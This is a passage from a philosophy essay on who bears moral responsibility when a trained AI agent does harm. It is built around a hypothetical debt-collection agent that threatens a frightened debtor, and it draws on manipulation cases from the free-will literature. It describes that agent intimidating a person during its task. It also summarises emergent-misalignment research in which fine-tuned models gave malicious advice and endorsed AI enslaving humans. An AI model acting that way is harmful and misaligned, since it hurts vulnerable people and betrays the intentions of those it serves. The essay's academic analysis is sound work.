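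An English murder case, *Field*, resembles training more closely than the bombs do. D had convinced V of his affection and knew that V had named him in his will. For months D secretly gave V drugs that left him confused, and V came to distrust his own mind. One evening D encouraged him to drink large amounts of whisky, and V died from the alcohol combined with a sedative. Although V knew what whisky was, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, accepting that his decision to drink was not an informed one because he did not know that D wanted the drink to kill him.

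Du Bois-Pedain finds this strained and prefers a principle from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. Feinberg held that the more predictable a person's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the causal connection, whether or not it is voluntary. He also asked how much of the behaviour comes from the earlier agent's push and how much from the later agent's own personality. D had spent months giving V reasons to drink, so V's choice did little to weaken the causal connection between D and the death.

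The developer does even worse than D on Feinberg's test, because D had to work on a personality that V already had, whereas the developer did much to form the agent's priorities and also gave it the job. If the developer's lawyers attribute the threat to the agent's own character, they are attributing it largely to the developer's training.

### Intended and negligent training

In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) defends a claim that directly covers variant A. In the paper's example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. In one version, he shoots Mouzone himself, with an 80 per cent chance of killing him, and succeeds. In the other, he tells a violent man named Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved. Stringer knows Omar well enough to estimate that there is again an 80 per cent chance of a killing. Omar could resist the desire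 for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

Blomberg knows of no legal system in which Stringer would be liable in the second version, but finds him equally responsible morally for the killing in both. In each version, Stringer directly controls only a small movement of his finger or lips. We still hold him responsible for the shooting, and Blomberg explains why with a general principle. You are responsible for an outcome if you are responsible for an act that caused it, and you intended and foresaw that the act would probably cause it in roughly the way it did. Stringer meets these conditions whether he causes the death with a bullet or through Omar. Unlike a bullet, Omar is also fully blameworthy, but this does not reduce Stringer's responsibility.

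Some philosophers reject the principle because they think luck cannot affect what we are responsible for. They would hold Stringer responsible only for what he directly controlled. But they would have to say this about the shooting too, so what he is responsible for could still be the same in both versions.

A more specific objection is that Omar is a less reliable instrument than a gun. He might have turned back if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Several philosophers conclude that people in Stringer's position lack the control that full responsibility requires. Blomberg replies that reliability matters mainly because it makes results easier to foresee, and that someone who can foresee the result of an unreliable chain of causes is still responsible for it. The objection is even weaker against a developer. Whether this debtor received a threat may have depended on small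 details of one chat, but an agent with a strong tendency to threaten frightened people will almost certainly threaten someone if it talks to thousands of debtors.

The developer in variant A is therefore fully responsible for the loss. It trained the agent to get money out of scared people, and the agent did so roughly as the developer intended. The developer is responsible even though it didn't know who this debtor would be, just as someone who leaves a bomb in a crowded station is responsible for harming people they couldn't have named.

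In variant B, the developer did not intend any threats. Blomberg thinks it plausible that a person who negligently brings about someone else's free wrongdoing is responsible for it, but less than fully blameworthy. In a case by Holly Smith that Blomberg cites, one person's negligence leads to harm through another person's action. A doctor fails to tell a colleague about a new finding that the usual treatment for premature infants has a harmful side effect. The colleague gives the treatment and an infant is harmed. Smith holds the first doctor blameworthy for the harm.

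The colleague in that case is innocent, while the debt-collection agent lied knowingly, if it can know anything. But that difference does not excuse the developer in variant B, because intimidation is the kind of harm its tests should have caught. The developer is less than fully responsible because it did not know what the agent would do. The more strongly it suspected, the more responsible it is, and the agent's decision does not reduce that responsibility further.

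### The argument for a responsibility gap

Variant C is the case that worries writers on the responsibility gap. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias argued that we hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible because they can predict and control it. An operator is responsible when the machine behaves as its manual describes, but not when its brakes fail without warning. Matthias thought that the makers of machines that learn are regularly in the same position as the operator whose brakes fail.

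Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar result by elimination. He asked who should be responsible if an autonomous weapon did something that we would call a war crime had a soldier done it. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. The commanding officer ordered its use but did not choose the target. The machine itself cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. With a little tidying, the two arguments share this form:

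1. A person or organisation is responsible for what a system does only if it could control and foresee that behaviour.
2. Neither the makers nor the users of a learning system can control or foresee some of the harm it does.
3. The system is not a responsible agent.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm that learning systems do.

A responsibility gap is a problem only if somebody ought to be responsible, and nobody ought to be responsible for the movements of the planets, for example. Sparrow thought that fighting a just war requires someone to bear responsibility for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic, in which case society would have to live with the gap.

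Critics can accept that the system is not a responsible agent and still reject the argument. The premise about control and foresight is true if it means that developers cannot predict each message their systems will write. But developers can be responsible for harm without predicting each message. A parent who leaves a loaded gun in a playroom is responsible if a child is shot, even though the parent could not predict which child would pick it up, or when. The premise supports a responsibility gap only if it means that developers cannot foresee even the kind of harm, which is false of variant B and may be false of many real cases.

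### Deployment and earlier choices

Developers also control whether a system runs. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that works by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots redesign the car to do without it. The robots would have done nothing if no one had pressed the button, and Calderonio denies that they decided anything, since they only executed a program that allowed them to adapt.

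Someone can cause an outcome by pressing a button without knowing what will follow, and Calderonio accepts that it may be too much to hold that person entirely responsible for an outcome they could neither foresee nor control. The choice to deploy matters more when the developer knows that it cannot predict its system, just as someone who lets an unfamiliar animal loose in a school playground can hardly plead afterwards that the animal was unpredictable. Even without control over the agent's particular acts, the developer has a good deal of control over the risk, because it can keep the system away from vulnerable people, have a human approve any message that mentions arrest, or not release the system.

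A related reply, called tracing, derives responsibility for a harm from an earlier act. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when he hits a pedestrian, but he could control whether he drank. The same reasoning applies to organisations. Kaiserman discusses the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank with the loss of nearly two hundred lives after sailing with its bow doors open. Prosecutors charged seven senior employees with manslaughter, but the judge threw out the cases against them. Communication inside the company was so poor that the prosecution could not prove they knew of earlier incidents, so the company's failings helped their defence. Kaiserman suggests that people in such a company may still be responsible for a disaster because they did not fix those failings earlier. An AI company in which test results never reach the people who approve releases would be in much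 the same position.

Responsibility can be traced back to an earlier act only if that act was itself faulty and the kind of harm that occurred was a foreseeable result of it. If the developer in variant C chose its data carefully, tested the agent on frightened debtors and found nothing wrong, there is no such act.

### Answering without being at fault

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that the developer would be morally responsible even then. Kiener understands responsibility as answerability, which means that others can intelligibly ask a person to explain and justify what they did. Kiener proposes that it is enough for the person to have caused or contributed to the harm and to have had a duty beforehand to guard against harm of that kind. Kiener calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault.

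The analogy is with Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he told the parents that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would be treating them with contempt. He owes them an account of what happened, even a short one, and an assurance that he took care. To explain why, Kiener adapts the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what a reason requires, it still gives us reason to do the next best thing. If you should take your children to the beach today but can't, you should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

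In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a self-driving car speed up when the road looks clear, and Dan fits fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car speeds up during a brief gap in the fog, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres, and Carol and Dan must both answer for it. The testers, regulators and interface designers are responsible too, so there is an abundance of responsible people where others saw a gap in responsibility. Kiener thinks this creates a different problem, because holding so many people to account is impractical and picking out a few is unfair.

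Not everyone will accept that the lorry driver is morally responsible. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that we are answerable only for what reflects our judgement, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. Kiener replies that, whether or not we call this moral responsibility, an effective practice of demanding answers may be enough, unless the answers reveal that somebody was at fault. This is persuasive for variant C. The debtor, like the child's parents, may want someone to blame. But if everyone really did take proper care, blaming someone would be unjust, as it would be after a road accident that was nobody's fault.

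Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, denies the gap on different grounds, arguing that it reduces to problems about collective agency and "many hands", where so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who was responsible for what. These problems are older than learning systems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a bad interface and a weak response to accident reports all played a part, and investigators found it hard to blame any single person. The debt-collection case is simpler in one respect. A single company built the agent and runs it, so the debtor can demand an answer from the company without knowing which engineer did what.

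### How far developers can foresee trained values

Whether the developer in variant C is also blameworthy depends on what it could reasonably have foreseen, and the evidence on that has changed quickly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The models then gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code, and some of their answers said that AI should enslave humans. This broad misconduct did not appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. So a developer could not have judged the danger from the code alone, because the effect also depended on what the request implied about the model's purpose.

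*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts surveyed before the original emergent misalignment result was published found it highly unexpected. A company that trained its debt-collection agent in 2024 therefore had a good excuse if the agent's ruthlessness came from training on an unrelated coding task. The excuse is much weaker at the end of 2026, because the effect is well known and researchers have shown that it can be partly predicted from the original model. The programmer of the early computer worm lost his excuse in the same way, but more slowly.

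Every developer now knows that training can produce values nobody intended. That knowledge is too general to make a company blameworthy for whatever its system does, just as knowing that lorries sometimes kill people does not make every lorry driver blameworthy. But it does give the company a duty to look for such values both before and after release. If the developer in variant C did this competently and found nothing, it must answer to the debtor but does not deserve blame. If it never tested how the finished agent treats frightened people, its position is close to that of the developer in variant B, even if its intentions were fair. Once the first complaint arrives, the company has been warned. If it then leaves the agent running unchanged, that decision makes it responsible for the next debtor's loss, whatever it could have foreseen during training.

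## Does an implanted motive excuse the one who acts on it?

The developer's lawyers argued that the agent made its own decision to threaten the debtor. Someone could similarly defend the agent by pointing out that it acted on a priority the company had trained into it. If that excuses the agent, only the developer is left to blame, however well the agent responds to reasons.

Philosophers have mostly examined this defence through manipulation cases, thought experiments in which one agent secretly implants the motives on which another acts. The victims are human adults, who are undoubtedly the kind of being that can be responsible, so the only question is whether the origin of their motives excuses them.

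### Beth, Sally and Ernie

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two equally talented philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works twelve hours a day and loves it. Beth has thought hard about how to live and values many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now wants to spend her days at her desk, and when she reflects on this she approves, because it fits everything else she values. Many readers still feel that only Ann's devotion to work is really her own.

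Cyr (2019), in *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, retells the story with Beth as a student whose professor has her brainwashed. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She weighs the reasons on both sides and decides to study. The brainwashing changed what she cares about, but she still works out for herself what to do.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) quotes at length a later case of Mele's in which the new motive leads to murder. Chuck enjoys killing people. When he was younger he had some qualms about cruelty, but he deliberately got rid of them. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth until a team of psychologists erases her values overnight and gives her Chuck's. She still has her memories, so she is surprised to wake up wanting to kill her neighbour George.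 But the wish fits her new values, and she sees no good reason against it as long as she can get away with it. She kills him that afternoon. Many people who hold Chuck responsible for his killings do not hold Sally responsible for hers, and Mele agrees.

In Mele's zygote case, the interference comes before birth. A goddess, Diana, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its exact present state, so she can work out which zygote, or fertilised egg, would grow into a man who will bring the event about. She assembles that zygote inside a woman. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, is mentally healthy, self-controlled and well informed. He thinks the matter over, judges that a certain act is best, and does it, bringing about the event as Diana planned.

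Mele excuses Sally but is agnostic about whether Ernie is responsible. Fischer notes his agnosticism in *The Zygote Argument remixed* (2011), and adds that Mele thinks compatibilists should say that Ernie is responsible. Mele did not change his position later. The review of his 2019 book, *Manipulated Agents*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes him as "officially agnostic about compatibilism". Secondary sources often wrongly credit him with the view that Ernie is not responsible. The abstract of Kearns's *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012) attributes to Mele the claim that Ernie is unfree, and Moore's *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (2024) gives a similar impression.

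### Professor Plum and the manipulation argument

The philosopher Derk Pereboom uses a series of four cases to argue that nobody is responsible if determinism is true. In each case Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons, and the cases differ only in what caused his selfishness. Plum always meets the conditions for responsibility that leading compatibilists have proposed. He acts in character and not from an irresistible desire, and he approves of the desire that moves him. He also responds to reasons in a stable and sane pattern, and can regulate his behaviour by moral reasons.

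- In Case 1, neuroscientists manipulate Plum's brain from a distance. In Pereboom's 2001 version they produce all his mental states, moment by moment. Critics objected that this Plum hardly acts at all, and in a later version the neuroscientists only press a button just before he starts to deliberate. They know that this will make his reasoning selfish enough for him to decide to kill White.
- In Case 2, the neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time. They cannot control him afterwards, but in the circumstances his programming leads to the murder.
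- In Case 3, Plum is an ordinary human being whose family and community rigorously trained him to be this selfish when he was too young to prevent it.
- In Case 4, Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic world, and ordinary causes made him exactly as selfish as in the other cases.

Pereboom expects us to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no step from one case to the next makes a relevant difference. In Case 2 the neuroscientists do their work years before the murder instead of moments before, but the delay does not seem to matter. The training in Case 3 is a more ordinary way of producing the same character. Case 4 has no special training, but Plum still cannot control the causes that made him selfish. So if Plum is not responsible in Case 1, he is not responsible in Case 4, and neither is anyone else in a deterministic world.

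Most manipulation arguments have this form:

1. The manipulated agent is not responsible for the act.
2. There is no relevant difference between the manipulated agent and an ordinary agent in a deterministic world.
3. Therefore, ordinary agents in a deterministic world are not responsible for their acts.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation for why Plum is not responsible in the first three cases is that his act results from a deterministic process that began with things beyond his control. Plum's act in Case 4 also results from such a process.

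A compatibilist has to reject one of the two premises. The hard-line reply rejects the first and holds that a manipulated agent who meets all the ordinary conditions of responsibility is responsible. The soft-line reply rejects the second and holds that the manipulated agent is not responsible, because he differs in some relevant way from ordinary agents. The philosopher Michael McKenna popularised these names. Many compatibilists give the hard-line reply to some cases and the soft-line reply to others.

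### The hard-line reply

Frankfurt took the hardest line, holding that if someone does something because he wants to, and is wholeheartedly behind that desire, then as far as his responsibility is concerned "it really does not matter how he got that way". He required only that the desire also fit reasonably well with the rest of the person's psychology. Sally's desire to kill George meets this standard, so Frankfurt would have to hold her responsible. He argued that circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and that it makes no difference whether they are natural forces or another person's schemes. Gary Watson also thinks that direct responsibility for an act depends on the agent's psychology at the time and not on how it came about.

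McKenna's reply, first published in 2008 and explained in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument* (2014), is more cautious. He begins with Case 4 and works backwards. Plum in Case 4 is as complex as anyone we know. He learned right from wrong as a child, resents being wronged, and can feel remorse for killing White. An open-minded person who has not decided whether determinism rules out responsibility should also be undecided about whether Plum is responsible. If, as Pereboom insists, neighbouring cases do not differ in any relevant way, that person should also be undecided about Case 3, and then about Cases 2 and 1. McKenna claims only that it is not clear that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1, without claiming to have shown that he is. This uncertainty would be enough to stop the argument at its first premise.

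Fischer treats Ernie in the same way. He imagines a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie because their contraception fails. Thirty years later, Ernie meets every compatibilist condition when he acts. It would be absurd to think that his responsibility depends on whether his parents wanted a baby. Fischer thinks it would also make no difference if they had hoped for a child with particular qualities, or had even intended him to do this act. He then asks why Diana's intentions should matter if theirs do not. Mele (2013), in *Manipulation, Moral Responsibility, and Bullet Biting*, answers that Diana's knowledge allows her to ensure that Ernie does the act, and invites readers to give John and Mary the same knowledge and see whether they still agree with Fischer. Fischer admits that people who start with Diana may reach the opposite conclusion, and he calls the result a stalemate. However,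 most people may not share the incompatibilist's starting point, since Cova concludes in *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start* that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases do not support the argument.

Pereboom had a good answer to McKenna. He argued that someone undecided about Case 4 should be open to considerations that might settle the matter, including Case 1. We don't usually notice the causes of our choices, but manipulation draws our attention to them. If we are sure that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and unsure about Case 4, it seems reasonable to let our judgement about Case 1 guide our judgement about Case 4.

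This depends on how much we should trust the judgement about Case 1. Kaiserman and others suspect that we notice how blameworthy the manipulators are and wrongly infer that their victim is not, which would be the pie fallacy again. We can test this with a case that has no manipulator. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as kind as Sally until a strange electromagnetic storm changes her values overnight in much the same way. She wakes up, deliberates and kills her neighbour. Nobody else is to blame for the killing, so anyone who excuses Natalie must have another reason. The pie fallacy may make us too ready to excuse Sally, but it is unlikely to be the only reason we excuse her.

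Sofia Jeppsson (2020) defends the hard line by asking us to look at the decision from the agent's own point of view. One of her examples, which Moore quotes, is a holographic doctor in a television series. An engineer programmed the doctor, but viewers get to know him as a full character and think about his reasons rather than his program, so he doesn't seem to them to lack responsibility.

Moore objects that the agent's own point of view can be wrong. If a scientist stimulates Plum's brain so that he thinks he is walking on a beach, we don't accept Plum's view of where he is. But this comparison is weak because there is no beach, whereas manipulated Plum really does want White dead and weigh up his reasons.

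Moore also imagines a scientist who makes Plum's arm shoot White while Plum has no wish to kill her. Even hard-liners agree that Plum is not responsible for this. The scientist then intervenes at earlier and earlier points in the causal chain, until he is manipulating Plum's brain, and Moore thinks that Plum is still not responsible. A hard-liner can answer that Plum becomes responsible once the scientist intervenes early enough to give him a motive. Plum then makes a decision based on that motive, whereas he decided nothing when the scientist moved only his arm.

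Hard-liners also disagree about how responsible a manipulated person is. McKenna thinks Sally can be just as responsible for her killing as Chuck is for his. Chuck is responsible for more things, because he is also responsible for having become a man who enjoys killing. Montminy and Tinney (2018) argue instead that Plum is less blameworthy in Case 1 than an ordinary murderer, because the manipulation makes it harder for him to do the right thing. If they are correct, a manipulated person may not be fully responsible, but this would be because the manipulation reduced his control. A storm that had the same effect on his control would reduce his responsibility just as much.

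### Does the history of a motive matter?

Most people who excuse Sally would point to what happened to her overnight. They are relying on a historical condition, which is a requirement that an agent came by its values in the right way, beyond how it is constituted now. Mele, in *Moral Responsibility: Agents' Histories and Little Agents* (2025), defends a condition of this kind. He holds that someone is not responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

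- For years before the manipulation, his values ruled out even a desire to do such a thing.
- He was morally responsible for having those values.
- Very recent manipulation, to which he did not consent and for which he is not responsible, suddenly and radically changed his values so that the act attracted him.
- As a result, either he cannot bring himself to do anything else, or he could do so only because of other values that the manipulation gave him and that are nothing like his old ones.

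All four are true of Sally. Mele's condition is negative, since it requires only that a responsible person not have a history like hers. He does not require any history at all, because imaginary beings that philosophers call instant agents might be responsible without one. One of them, Athena, is created by magic as an adult with beliefs and values, and can drop any value she does not want to keep. Mele is not sure that Athena is possible, but if she is, she may well be responsible for the first thing she does.

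Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process behind a person's acts be his own, and they think he makes it his own by taking responsibility for it. To do this, he must see that his choices have effects in the world, see himself as a fair target for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and have based these beliefs on his evidence in an appropriate way. Someone who has just had secret brain surgery has not taken responsibility for the process now behind his acts.

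Mele doubts that it matters how a person acquired these beliefs. In his example, Phil is a kind man who thinks, for philosophical reasons, that nobody is a fair target for praise or blame. One night brain surgeons replace this belief with its opposite. The next day Phil helps to build a house for charity, as he often does at weekends, but this time he thinks he deserves some credit. Fischer and Ravizza seem committed to the conclusion, which few people would accept, that he deserves none because his new view of himself came from the surgeons and not from his evidence.

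Historical conditions face a more general problem, which is that the manipulator can start earlier. Ernie had no previous values for Diana to erase, so Mele's condition does not excuse him. He has also had thirty years to take responsibility for how he makes decisions. McKenna therefore thinks the soft-line reply usually just delays the problem. Whatever condition a compatibilist proposes, the incompatibilist can describe a new victim who meets it. To prevent this, the compatibilist would have to show that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no convincing way to do so.

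A compatibilist can still combine the two replies by excusing Sally and holding Ernie responsible. This is reasonable, because Sally lost a character she had helped to create, and Ernie did not. But it depends heavily on people's responsibility for their earlier values, and nobody is responsible for the values they started with. McKenna has argued that a young child's values are "just dumb luck," so their origin cannot matter when the child first becomes responsible for something. In *On Manipulated Agents and History-Sensitive Compatibilism*, McKenna (2021) recommends a historical condition for mature agents only and a different theory for toddlers.

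Mele is not convinced. He imagines Mickey, a nice little boy who is just becoming old enough to be responsible for what he does. Manipulators give Mickey a nasty child's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. Mele thinks it would be unfair to blame him. Mickey had already learned a little from the results of his own behaviour, so he had some control over his earlier values, even if not enough to be responsible for them. He would also have been very unlikely to do anything nasty without the manipulation.

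Other soft-line replies focus on the manipulator. De Marco and Cyr's *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses the view that victims are not responsible because they are subject to someone else's will. Unlike Mele's condition, this view could excuse Ernie as well as Sally, since both carry out another agent's plan. But it does not excuse Natalie, because a storm has no plan. Anyone who thinks Natalie and Sally should get the same verdict needs another explanation.

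Several philosophers have recently replied that manipulation differs from determinism. Latham and Tierney (2022) point out that a manipulator singles out one person, whereas determinism would affect everyone equally. Moore responds that we could imagine billions of manipulators, each assigned to a different person, and that nobody would seem more responsible as a result. Deery and Nahmias (2023) argue that even in a deterministic world Diana could not perfectly predict what Ernie will do. Mele had already noted that on one theory of natural laws, inspired by David Hume, the laws partly depend on what happens in the future, so Diana could not know them in advance. But perfect prediction may not be essential. If there were a small chance that Sally would faint before killing George, her psychologists could not be certain of success, and she would seem no more responsible when they succeeded.

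None of this settles whether an AI system is more like Sally or Ernie. But Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that designed systems generally lack the autonomy that responsibility requires, with possible exceptions for some kinds of design.

### Accepting the conclusion

Incompatibilists can accept the manipulation argument. Robert Kane does, and still believes that people are often responsible, because he thinks some of our choices are not determined. In *Dimensions of Responsibility*, Kane (2019) distinguishes responsibility for expressing one's will (one's character, motives and purposes) in action from responsibility for having that will. Someone in a deterministic world could be free to act on the will they have. But to have what Kane calls ultimate responsibility, they must have helped form that will through earlier, undetermined choices.

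Kane uses B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two* to show why he thinks this is necessary. The people in Skinner's community do whatever they want, without coercion or punishment, and its founder calls it the freest place on earth. But the community has conditioned them since childhood to want only what they can have. They are wholehearted about their desires, so they meet Frankfurt's standard, but Kane denies that their wills are their own, because other people created their purposes.

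Undetermined choices do not solve the whole problem, however. De Marco and Cyr adapt another of Mele's cases, in which manipulators give murderous values to a kind woman called Paru, who dislikes her twin neighbours. Until the last moment, nothing determines whether she will kill one twin, kill the other or fall unconscious. She kills the first twin. Paru could have done otherwise, yet she seems no more responsible than Sally. Kane can reply that Paru did not form the will on which she acted, but that reply relies on her history, and a compatibilist like Mele can say the same. Kane also has to explain how a person controls an undetermined choice, since the result can seem only a matter of luck.

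Pereboom goes further than Kane and concludes that nobody deserves blame. The manipulation argument applies only to deterministic worlds, so he also argues that we would lack the control needed to deserve blame if our choices were partly a matter of chance. We might have that control if we could cause our choices without anything else causing us to do so, but he thinks we have no good evidence that we can.

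Pereboom's scepticism is about what he calls basic desert. Someone deserves blame in this sense just because they knowingly did wrong, whether or not blaming them would do any good. He can therefore accept criticising people, or stopping them from doing more harm, as long as something other than basic desert justifies it.

Kearns raises a dilemma for arguments like Pereboom's. If manipulation takes away a person's responsibility, then manipulated people differ in a relevant way from ordinary determined people, which the second premise denies. If it does not, then the manipulation is not essential to the argument, and we should be just as willing to excuse determined people whom nobody has manipulated. Kearns offers cases of such people and finds that we are less willing to excuse them.

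Paru's case makes it harder to believe the sceptic's reply that manipulation removes responsibility only because it is one way of being subject to causes beyond our control, and that we overlook the other ways because they are familiar. We excuse Paru even though her choice was undetermined, which suggests that we are reacting to the sudden replacement of her values. Pereboom could respond that she, too, lacks the control that responsibility requires, but he would need his separate argument about chance to show this, because the intuition about Case 1 does not establish it.

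### What each position implies about sharing

We can compare the positions by changing the debt-collection case so that both parties are human. Suppose a manager employs a kind debt collector who would never threaten anyone. The manager, whom nobody has manipulated, secretly has him brainwashed overnight so that he cares most about recovering money. The next morning the collector threatens a frightened debtor into paying, as the manager intended.

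| Position | The collector | The manager | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard line | Responsible, and fully so if his control is intact | Fully responsible | Both, and both can be fully responsible |
| Soft line with a historical condition | Not responsible | Fully responsible | Only the manager |
| Kane's view | Not ultimately responsible, since he did not form his new will | Responsible if he formed his own will through undetermined choices | At most the manager |
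| Pereboom's scepticism | Does not deserve blame | Does not deserve blame | Neither, in the sense that involves deserving blame |

On the hard line, the collector and the manager are in the same position as Frankfurt's willing addict and the person who made him addicted. The collector cannot excuse himself by pointing to the manager, and the manager cannot excuse himself by pointing to the collector's decision. (Whether the manager would have any standing to blame the collector, a question that Patrick Todd has raised about manipulators, is a separate matter.)

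On the soft line, only the manager is responsible, but the collector's responsibility has not passed to the manager, just as a drugged attacker's responsibility does not pass to the poisoner. The collector would have the same excuse if a storm had changed his values.

The excuse may also be temporary, because Mele's condition applies only to very recent manipulation. If the collector is still threatening people five years later, after many chances to reconsider, the condition no longer excuses him, although some other historical condition might.

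Pereboom's scepticism is the only position in the table that excuses the manager, and it excuses the collector for the same reason. The manager did not choose his genes or his upbringing, and is in the same situation as Plum in Case 4. So are the neuroscientists who manipulate Plum in Case 1. If people who are manipulated are excused because their actions have causes beyond their control, the people who manipulate them are excused too.

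A developer therefore cannot use scepticism to move blame onto its system. If its engineers do not deserve blame because their choices resulted from causes they did not control, then the system does not deserve blame for its threat either, since the threat also resulted from causes the system did not control, including the engineers' choices.

Even if scepticism about responsibility is correct, the developer would still have a duty to test what it releases, and a court could still make it pay compensation. Some philosophers have based responsibility itself on the effects of holding people to account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Moritz Schlick, who argued in 1930 that to ask who is responsible is to ask whom we should punish or reward to influence behaviour. Someone who agrees with Schlick would have good reason to hold the developer responsible, because it decides how to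 train the next system.

None of the four positions implies that implanting a motive is excusable but acting on it is not, so a developer cannot use any of them to argue that its system alone is to blame.

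## Is designing an AI system's values like manipulating a person?

Unlike the brainwashed debt collector, the debt-collection agent did not lose a kind character that it had helped to form, so Mele's condition does not excuse it. This seems to put the agent in the same position as Ernie, whom many compatibilists hold responsible.

Some philosophers object that if we excuse the collector because someone else chose his new values, we should also excuse a machine whose makers chose its values from the start.

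### Values that the agent cannot shed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, understands the consequences of its acts, and reflects critically on its values. They argue that it may still not be responsible, because responsibility also depends on how the robot came to be this way. People who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as emotions, and engineers can reply that they will build it into the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this reply by granting the robot these capacities from the start.

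They draw on Mele's case of Beth and on his account of compulsion in the same book. Roughly, a value is compelled if the agent's own psychology prevents it from doing anything that would enable it to drop or greatly weaken the value, and the agent did not arrange this itself. Mele mostly discusses people who had other values first. But he also imagines a devil who creates an agent with unsheddable values already in place. The devil overrides nothing, since the agent did not exist before, yet Mele still counts these values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä's argument then runs roughly as follows:

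1. An agent is morally responsible only if it is autonomous, at least to some degree.
2. An agent is not autonomous when it acts on compelled values.
3. Engineers have to give a robot some goals, because without any it would do nothing, not even learn.
4. The robot cannot shed these goals, and they guide everything it learns afterwards.
5. Therefore, the robot is not autonomous, and so not responsible, when its actions are rooted in them.

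The fourth step explains why Hakli and Mäkelä don't think it matters that a robot can learn to do things its makers never predicted. Their example of a built-in goal is a reward function, the score that a learning system tries to maximise. This example fits a language model less well, because the score changes the model during training, but the finished model can act without it and may never have represented it. Still, if the debt-collection agent cannot stop putting money first, that priority is as unsheddable as a reward function.

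A more serious difficulty is that humans also start with goals they did not choose. A baby wants food and comfort long before it can control its mental life, and these wants guide what it learns. Hakli and Mäkelä add that compulsion can occur without an agent causing it. This makes the difficulty worse, because evolution can then compel us in the same sense.

They reply that only some ways of determining a character leave autonomy intact. They describe a man whose tyrannical father raises him to be a soldier. He becomes a mercenary, but after a couple of years of killing he grows uneasy, gives up nearly all his values and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that a robot could change its values in this way.

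But the son's unease may have come from a sympathy for other people that he was born with and could not have shed. If so, a compelled value made his change of heart possible, and the change was still his own. A machine with some fixed values could likewise use them to criticise its other values. The debt-collection agent would be more like the son if something it had learned from human writing, such as an aversion to cruelty, could lead it to care less about money.

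### Design as covert control

Kane uses the term "covert nonconstraining control" for cases in which people do as they wish, but someone else has secretly arranged what they wish for, as in the community in *Walden Two*. Designing a machine resembles this kind of manipulation because the designer chooses the machine's goal and how the machine will pursue it. Without those choices, the designer could not count on the result. If design is a form of covert control, every designed machine is always excused from responsibility for what it does.

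According to this argument, letting the machine rewrite its own code would not remove the excuse, because the machine would judge each change by standards that came from the original design. Adding randomness would not remove it either, because a machine that picks between two options at random has not formed an intention of its own, and its designer chose the options.

If having a designer excused an AI system from responsibility, it would also excuse the developer, which is a company designed by its founders. The usual answer is that a company consists of people, who can change its aims for reasons its founders never considered. Hakli and Mäkelä, however, summarise an argument that a group is always under its members' control, so the members are ultimately responsible. On that view, the blame in variant A falls on the people who chose the training data and approved the release.

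Even someone who accepts the comparison with covert control can make an exception for systems whose designers specify their values only loosely. Suppose engineers build a robot to make people happy, but give it only a general idea of happiness and leave it to learn the rest from the people it meets. The robot may have enough freedom to be responsible for what it does. It is hard to say how loose the design would have to be, but an agent built to put debt recovery first is unlikely to qualify.

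Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, allows no such exception. Popa accepts that AI systems can set sub-goals, but argues that these always serve goals that people have chosen, so the systems cannot be morally responsible. In Popa's example, an app that monitors mental health learns to treat unclear answers as signs of danger. This caution makes sense only because the designers wanted people to seek help. If the app fails, the designers are responsible, and possibly also the clinicians who thought it suitable for the patient.

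This is a good reason to hold the designers responsible, but a weaker reason to excuse the system. An employee can be responsible for choosing a cruel way to meet a target that somebody else set. Popa still needs to argue that the source of a goal matters more for a machine than for an employee.

### Training and upbringing

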